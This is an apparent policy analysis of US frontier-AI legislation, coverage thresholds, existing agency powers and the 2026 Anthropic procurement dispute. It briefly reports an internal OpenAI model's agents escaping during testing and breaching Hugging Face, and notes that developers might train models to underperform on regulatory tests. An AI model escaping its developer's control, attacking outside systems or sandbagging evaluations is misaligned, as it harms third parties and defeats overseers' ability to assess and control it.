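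On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent body would oversee companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, and the body could audit the companies. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

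On September 29, 2025, the senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket's summary, developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Under the bill's text as copied on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these duties, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

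This comes close to a licence, since a company could not lawfully release a model without first taking part in the evaluation programme and supplying information. But the ban does not mention passing the tests, so a developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no further action by June 2026. A wide-ranging draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office also included an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

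The Trump administration's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaims mandatory licensing and provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the details in August but did not publish them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this arrangement is voluntary only in name. If so, developers are worse off in one respect than under a licensing statute, because the public cannot read the standard and a company may have no formal decision to challenge in court.

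By the autumn of 2026, the main proposals in Congress relied on emergency powers instead of licences. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft under negotiation in the Senate all took this approach. The Senate draft would also reportedly impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had reportedly stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Earlier that month, Hawley and Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

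Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a narrower version. Under its draft, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

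Some Democrats and their allies want to go further than licensing. Crowell & Moring report that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of designing better versions of themselves until federal safeguards are in place. It would also make it a crime for a company's employees to deploy an unauthorised system. Trump could still veto any of these bills in the new Congress, and he has shown no interest in requiring federal approval for new models by statute.

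## Which models or companies should the law cover?

A licensing or reporting law binds only the models and companies that fit its definitions. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, and the FRONTIER Act would use the same number. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, and so reaches more models. A threshold of 10^23 would reach far more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, LawAI's main article on the subject, reports that more than 200 models had passed 10^23 by the time it appeared, while only the largest had passed 10^25.

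A legislature could also leave "frontier model" undefined. Bullock and colleagues (2024) warned in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that cautious companies would then spend money obeying rules that might not apply to them, while others would break the law by accident.

Drafters can decide who is covered in four main ways: by the computation used in training, by what the model can do, by the developer's size or spending, or by letting an agency designate particular models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing triggers for coverage by when a developer learns it is covered, how hard the trigger is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The four compare roughly as follows on those criteria.

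| Trigger | When the developer knows | How hard it is to measure | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly easy, though no standard method exists | Data centre operators with usage records |
| Measured capability | After training | Hard, because tests and results vary | Testers with access to the model |
| Size or spending | When it sets its budget | Fairly easy, once the law defines AI spending | Auditors with access to the accounts |
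| Agency designation | When the agency decides | Depends on the agency's criteria | A court, if the developer sues |

### Counting the operations

Models generally become more capable as developers use more computation to train them. Training a frontier model also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups.

Biden's officials had a further reason to choose 10^26 operations. Bullock and colleagues noted that the most capable models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so nobody yet had experience with models above the threshold. Hadfield and colleagues used similar reasoning for the registry they proposed in 2023. They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of larger models, and they did not claim that danger began at that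 size.

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

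For a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters and 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens of training data, the calculation is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold.

Some models, however, use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. A model with 49 billion active parameters and the same training data needs about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the American and the European thresholds, even if the model has a trillion parameters in total. Its developer would have to train it on about 17 times as much data to reach 10^26 operations.

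### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reported that these later stages once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and that observers now put the figure at 10 to 20%.

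Whether a law covers a model can depend on whether it counts the computation used after pretraining. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer spends 9 × 10^25 on pretraining. If later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is covered only if the law counts those stages. The EU's law counts the computation used for everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

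Other cases are harder to settle. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and a statute would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan also asked what should happen if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design that its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold.

The formula also omits the computation a model uses to answer questions, called inference. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of laws with compute thresholds, found none that attached a duty to inference.

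Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two LawAI researchers writing in their own names, defended training compute against this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They pointed out that when two models use the same amount of inference compute, the one with more training compute still tends to perform better. This is a good reason to rank models by training compute, but a weaker reason to rely on a fixed threshold, because a small model that uses a lot of inference compute may match a larger one that uses little.

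Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, developers could match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 6 × 10^24, roughly what the smaller model in the example used.

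LawAI's article therefore recommends treating the threshold as a filter. A model that crosses it would receive closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine what happens next. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage arrangement against the complaint that many large models are harmless, since a harmless model would only have to go through the tests. But the filter would miss small, dangerous models. Some specialised biology models need so little computation that Biden's order gave them a separate threshold of 10^23.

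### Testing what a model can do

A law could define frontier models by their abilities rather than by a proxy. California legislators tried a version of this in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The draft that passed the state senate in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. As algorithms improved, the second test would have covered powerful models that needed less computation.

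After companies objected, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. The performance test in the May draft had kept the bill from missing capable models that were cheap to train. As Bullock and colleagues explained, the cost test in the final bill had the opposite effect, keeping it from covering too many models as computing power became cheaper.

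*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition adjusts as the best models improve, so no agency would need to update a numerical threshold. But a developer's legal status would depend on what its competitors released, and a model could no longer be covered by the law while remaining just as dangerous.

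A capability test can only be run after training, so it is a poor trigger for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Different tests can also give different results, and a developer might train its model to do badly on the ones that trigger regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan added that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation.

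### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the figure as an illustration. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

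Like Anderljung and colleagues, they compared AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. An AI developer might let a rival government steal the design of a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety decisions. Rules about the properties of individual models would miss these problems. A company could also run dozens of small models together, each below a threshold.

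Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A covered company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

Most of these advantages come from the duties, so they do not require a spending trigger. A law could cover every company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that this hybrid would bring many of the same benefits and called it a sensible intermediate step. The argument specific to a spending trigger is that it should need updating less often, because the list of companies able to spend $1 billion changes more slowly than the technology.

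A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. This problem is manageable because banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and so few companies develop frontier AI that such a restructuring would be obvious.

The more serious weakness is that a small company could build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, so they considered general measures of company size undesirable. They also worried that such measures would cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The sample clause largely avoids this by counting only AI spending, but it could still miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that they had no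 very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, but thought the leading developers would still need rules of their own.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by basing coverage on both a model's compute and its developer's revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

### The model that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a useful test of these triggers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased internal OpenAI model. SB 53's reporting rules cover incidents involving such a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. In its advice to California, LawAI noted that public data do not confirm whether this model crossed that threshold. OpenAI presumably knows, but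 outsiders cannot tell whether the law applied to the model.

A $1 billion spending trigger would almost certainly have covered OpenAI and therefore the internal model. A capability trigger might have come too late, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing their hacking skills. An agency could have designated the model only if someone had told it that the model existed. The incident is therefore good evidence that at least the duty to report incidents should apply to the company rather than to individual models, as LawAI has since recommended to California. It is much weaker evidence about which companies to cover, since OpenAI would qualify under almost any definition.

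The EU's AI Act applies to models on the EU market, but it is unclear whether it covers purely internal ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, was also involved in the attack, and LawAI considers its involvement the more natural basis for reporting the incident in Europe.

### Who should be able to change the definition?

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission may consider test results, the size of the training data and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert it to models it has missed. This allows the law to cover some models that a compute threshold alone would miss, but a developer below the threshold cannot be sure in advance whether the law will apply to it.

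A more modest power would let an agency update the threshold without picking out individual models. A number fixed in a statute is clear and gives companies fewer grounds to challenge it in court, but only the legislature can change it. American export controls on supercomputers show how a numerical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues described the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

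Agencies can be slow too. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, collected estimates of six months to more than four years for a federal rule, with an average of a year and a half at the Department of Transportation. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a new threshold that took a year and a half to issue would be out of date by a factor of four when it was published. Congress could shorten the wait by letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

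Legislators may fear that an agency with this power would eventually regulate ordinary chatbots. To prevent this, Arnold and Bernardo suggested a purpose clause, which could, for example, allow updates to cover only models that are the most advanced to date in at least one field or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. They also recommended reviews at predictable intervals so that companies could plan.

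Courts are more likely to uphold an agency's definition when Congress has expressly told the agency to write one. The wording of that power also determines what the agency can change. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold of 10^26 operations after 2026, but not the $100 million cost test or the decision to count training compute. The agency therefore could not have responded to o1 by counting inference compute.

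## What can agencies do under statutes already in force?

In a July 2024 memo, the Institute for Law & AI surveyed what agencies could do under existing statutes, without the new legislation that a full licensing regime would need. The institute thought that a president usually should not create a licensing programme for a major new technology without Congress, even where there might be a legal argument for doing so.

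The memo covers eleven groups of powers, ranked by how useful they would be. The lawyers deliberately included some that officials were unlikely to use and some that would probably face serious legal challenges. The table gives LawAI's 2024 estimates of how likely the government was to use each for this purpose.

| Rank | Power | What the government can do with it | Likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|
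| 1 | Defense Production Act | Demand information, approve industry agreements, direct supplies, pay subsidies | In use; more use reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export controls | Require licences for exports, including software and data | In use; more use likely |
| 3 | Emergency powers | Restrict dealings with foreigners; seize or close some devices | In use for foreign dealings; unlikely for devices |
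| 4 | Federal funding conditions | Attach safety terms to contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | FTC consumer protection | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; study an industry | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| 6 | Foreign investment review | Block foreign purchases of American companies | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Prohibit disclosure of nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without a new law |
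| 8 | Copyright law | Penalise some ways of training models | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 9 | Antitrust law | Shelter cooperation on safety research | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Punish help with making such weapons | Unlikely |
| 11 | Federal Select Agent Program | Control access to dangerous germs and toxins | Unlikely |

The powers near the bottom apply to frontier AI only in narrow cases. The Atomic Energy Act might cover a model that could reveal nuclear weapon designs, but it does not cover a model for being good at hacking. Foreign investment review can stop a Chinese company from buying an American chip maker, but it does not cover what an American-owned developer trains.

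LawAI's ranking suggests which powers might be worth trying, but LawAI did not estimate the odds that any of these uses would survive a lawsuit, because the result would depend on how officials used the powers.

### Demanding information under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president steer industry towards military needs. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Four of the original seven titles have expired, but the other three still give the president several ways to influence AI companies.

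Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to enforce or administer the Act. The Commerce Department exercises this power for him, mostly by surveying industries that matter to defence. Each survey normally describes an industry at one point in time. The department last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994.

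Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the power more aggressively. It directed the department to require developers of the largest models to report continually on their training runs and the security around them, who held the models' weights and how those weights were protected, and red-team test results. The department announced on social media in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports. When LawAI published its memo six months later, the department had not issued a proposed rule or disclosed any details.

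In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would require developers to notify it every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to notify the department. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists had already questioned the legality of the reporting requirement. Some argued that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, and others argued that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI's memo called both arguments legally dubious. They look weak because a duty to report does not stop anyone from training a model, and section 705 does not require a declared emergency.

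A better objection is that section 705 covers only information that helps the government carry out the Act, and it is not obvious which of the Act's other powers would need quarterly reports on safety tests. The government could reply that the military will depend on these models, so officials must know whether the models are reliable before deciding whether to support or direct their production.

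LawAI was more troubled by the history of section 705, which presidents had not used to demand reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime industrial surveys, saying they would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark does not bind a court, but it suggests that Biden's demand was unusual.

No court ruled on the question. Trump revoked the order before the department finalised the regulation. Section 705 did not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could make the same demand again if Congress keeps the Act in force.

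### Voluntary agreements and control of supplies

If competing AI companies agreed to limit the size of their training runs, they would risk an antitrust lawsuit, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, however, the president can approve a voluntary agreement that contributes to national defence, and a company then has a defence against antitrust claims over anything it does to carry out the agreement.

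LawAI suggested that developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or pause the growth of training runs. It thought the result could work like a voluntary licensing system. But a company could refuse to join, and if even one large developer did, the others might abandon a pause.

In June 2026 Trump invoked section 708 for munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he had been working since around September to launch a voluntary agreement. If an agreement on AI took as long to arrange, developers could release a new generation of models in the meantime.

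Companies cannot refuse orders under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Its priorities power lets the government require companies to fill its contracts first, so a chip maker, for instance, has to fill a Pentagon order before a private one. The allocations power is broader and, on its face, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities in whatever way he considers necessary for national defence.

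LawAI described how an administration could use these powers to create a partial licensing system. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order other developers to prioritize different work over training a dangerous model. LawAI called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and considered it unlikely. Its rating of "reasonably likely" for Title I makes more sense for milder uses, such as giving the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis.

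No president has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priorities power to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict it. The president must also first find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might qualify, but these findings concern shortages, and the reason to restrict a frontier model would be that it is dangerous.

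Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government fund production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Officials could attach safety conditions to the money, but the conditions would bind only companies that accepted the money.

### The Act's expiry date

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and Congress has since extended them for only months at a time. The latest deadline, December 11, 2026, appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a text written for the stopgap funding act. Trump signed that act on September 2, as National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports.

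If the Defense Production Act lapsed again, Title I's main powers would end, but section 708 would survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions with no expiry date. Section 705 is not on that list, but its wording lets the president collect information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, so a lapse might not immediately end the power to demand reports.

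In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would also cap presidential control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market at one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. Since presidents declare national emergencies themselves, the emergency requirement might not prevent a president from allocating chips to favoured developers. The time limit would rule out a lasting licensing system based on this power.

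By August the bill had no companion in the Senate. Congress renewed the Act through the annual defence bill in December 2025, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the future of this year's defence bill as "uncertain and politically complicated".

### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or its nationals. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents mainly use the Act for economic sanctions. LawAI reported that the Act was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies presidents had declared under the modern procedure, which dates from 1976.

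An administration could use IEEPA to make American developers pass safety tests before selling access to a model abroad, or to make foreign developers pass them before selling in the United States. It could not easily use the statute to regulate an American company that trained a model at home and sold it only to Americans.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 Trump tried to use the Act to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban, partly because they found that it probably restricted exempt material. It is unclear whether the exemptions also cover a model's weights. A developer could argue that a file of weights is information in digital form. The government could answer that people don't read weights like a book and use them only to run a model.

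Biden's order relied on IEEPA to track foreign developers through the companies that rent them computing power. Export controls prevent a Chinese company from buying the best American chips, but it might rent the same chips through a cloud provider. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train an advanced model capable of aiding cyberattacks.

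This proposal was less controversial than the demand for information under the Defense Production Act. The department had not finalised it when Biden left office. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction about AI training. But an order from his own first term had already called for customer identification, and it remained in force.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include tariffs. Trump had used that power to impose tariffs on most of the world. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine.

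The ruling left intact the president's power to block or restrict particular foreign transactions, so it does little to weaken the legal basis for the cloud rule. It does more to weaken the case for basing a general safety regime on the word "regulate". Nearly every frontier developer has foreign customers, but if a president cited those customers as grounds for requiring safety tests of all the developers' models, a court might well doubt that Congress meant to grant that power in a statute about foreign emergencies.

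LawAI also examined section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, under which a president can close or take over certain electronic devices in an emergency. The definition of a device might include the computers in a data centre. No president had ever used the provision, and LawAI thought a president was unlikely to use it for AI.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

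Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it helps criminals run scams, and fraudsters use it to empty pensioners' bank accounts. The injury is substantial, and the victims could hardly have avoided it, since they may never have used the model. The developer would probably point to the model's benefits for millions of honest customers, so the FTC would do better to challenge the decision to skip the tests than the release itself.

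LawAI saw a precedent in the FTC's lawsuits over data security. The agency argued that failing to protect customers' data was an unfair practice, and most of the companies settled, agreeing to adopt better security and allow outside audits. In several cases the FTC also required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. LawAI thought similar cases against AI developers could produce something like licensing, one company at a time, as a stopgap until Congress acted.

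Such cases would sometimes require the FTC to hold a developer responsible for giving criminals the means to deceive people. The FTC used this theory in 2024 against Rytr, whose software could write fake product reviews, and obtained a settlement. It set the settlement order aside in December 2025, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation. This suggests the current FTC would be reluctant to bring the cases LawAI had in mind.

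Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand confidential business information to study an industry, without accusing any company of wrongdoing. LawAI considered the FTC somewhat likely to help track the development of frontier models, and section 6(b) suits that purpose better than a lawsuit.

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It is unclear which power the FTC is using. An inquiry into a whole industry resembles a 6(b) study, which usually leads to a report. But the FTC can also demand documents from several companies at once if it suspects they have violated section 5, and that kind of investigation can end in lawsuits or settlements.

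Even an active FTC would have trouble using consumer protection law against the most serious risks. LawAI cited commentators who called section 5 of the FTC Act an "awkward tool" for national security problems such as weapons development, which the agency has not traditionally handled.

### Conditions on federal money

The government can also set conditions when it buys AI. The Procurement Act lets the president make policy for federal contracts, and courts generally uphold orders under it that have a "reasonably close nexus" to the Act's goal of economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI considered this test lenient and expected courts to uphold an order putting safety conditions in every federal AI contract.

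Officials could add the conditions to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases. The regulation already requires clauses about ozone-depleting chemicals in contracts for refrigerators. An AI clause could bar a contractor from releasing any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. A developer with even one federal contract would then need approval for models it sold to the public.

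The developer could avoid the condition by giving up its federal work. As a partial remedy, LawAI suggested in its memo that contractors be forbidden to do business with companies that broke the safety conditions. LawAI called this novel and aggressive but predicted that courts would probably uphold it.

That prediction looks optimistic. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking Biden from using the Procurement Act to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, although a fourth court sided with him. Testing the AI that the government buys is much more closely related to good purchasing than vaccination is. But it is harder to argue that stopping a contractor from releasing a different model to the public makes federal purchasing more efficient.

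In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write those standards into their contracts.

Presidents have less freedom to set conditions on grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. Even so, Biden's order planned to require recipients of federal research money to follow a framework for screening customers who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a biological weapon.

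### A survey of other agencies

In 2019 Trump told agencies to review their powers over AI, and later guidance required them to list the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services answered in detail. In June 2024, a month before LawAI's memo, two progressive groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, tried to fill part of this gap. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues made more than 80 recommendations for the White House and for agencies responsible for labour, education, housing and finance.

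They were mainly interested in how businesses and public bodies use AI, for example to choose tenants or approve loans. They wrote no chapters on the FTC or the Commerce Department, which they thought were already making progress. Those two agencies are central to LawAI's memo, so the studies overlap less than their titles suggest.

LawAI and the two progressive groups would both use federal contracts, but for different purposes. LawAI considered conditions that would control the development and release of frontier models. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024), a summary by the groups' leaders, proposed requiring contractors to test the software they use to manage employees. Contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, so the condition would affect many people outside AI companies.

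Klarman and Conner also proposed that regulators designate Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "systemically important financial market utilities" because of their cloud services. The Federal Reserve would then supervise them under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law. That supervision might give officials some influence over the data centres where developers train frontier models. But the statute defines these utilities as operators of systems that transfer, clear or settle financial transactions, and a cloud company could argue that it only rents computers to the businesses that run such systems.

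Like LawAI, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues did not assess how each proposal would fare in court, but they said someone would have to before an agency acted. Klarman and Conner were less cautious, describing their proposals as "already authorized under existing law" on July 1, 2024, three days after *Loper Bright* made such claims easier to challenge.

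## What happened when existing powers were used against Anthropic in 2026?

The Trump administration used two existing powers against Anthropic in 2026. In March, the Defense Department excluded the company from its supply chain under procurement law. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models under export control law, which LawAI had ranked second among the existing powers it surveyed. Congress passed the main statutes between 2010 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, so officials and judges had to work out how to apply them to a frontier model.

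### A dispute over two contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for its commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

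In autumn 2025, the department demanded a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but would not give a supplier a veto over the military. The department could have bought from another developer, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

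Instead, on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that military suppliers could not use Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

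### One exclusion, two statutes

Hegseth made the exclusion formal on March 3, and Anthropic received notices under two statutes the next day. One was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010 because it feared that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. The other was 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both let the department exclude a risky supplier from its own purchases and from certain work that other contractors do for it.

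The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the small differences mattered a great deal in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
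| Court that heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down on August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA designation, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the wider ban. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026), but the injunction stayed in force until Lin's final ruling.

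On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The judges weighed a mainly financial risk to one company against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Anthropic therefore could not work on defence contracts while the cases continued, but it could keep working with other agencies.

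### The California ruling

The government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military and had become hostile in the press. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

Anthropic responded with evidence that it could not see the department's prompts and could not access, alter or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. The government offered no rebuttal and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

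Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, such as sabotage and hacking, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. Many software suppliers could try to hide something harmful in an update, and in her view Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

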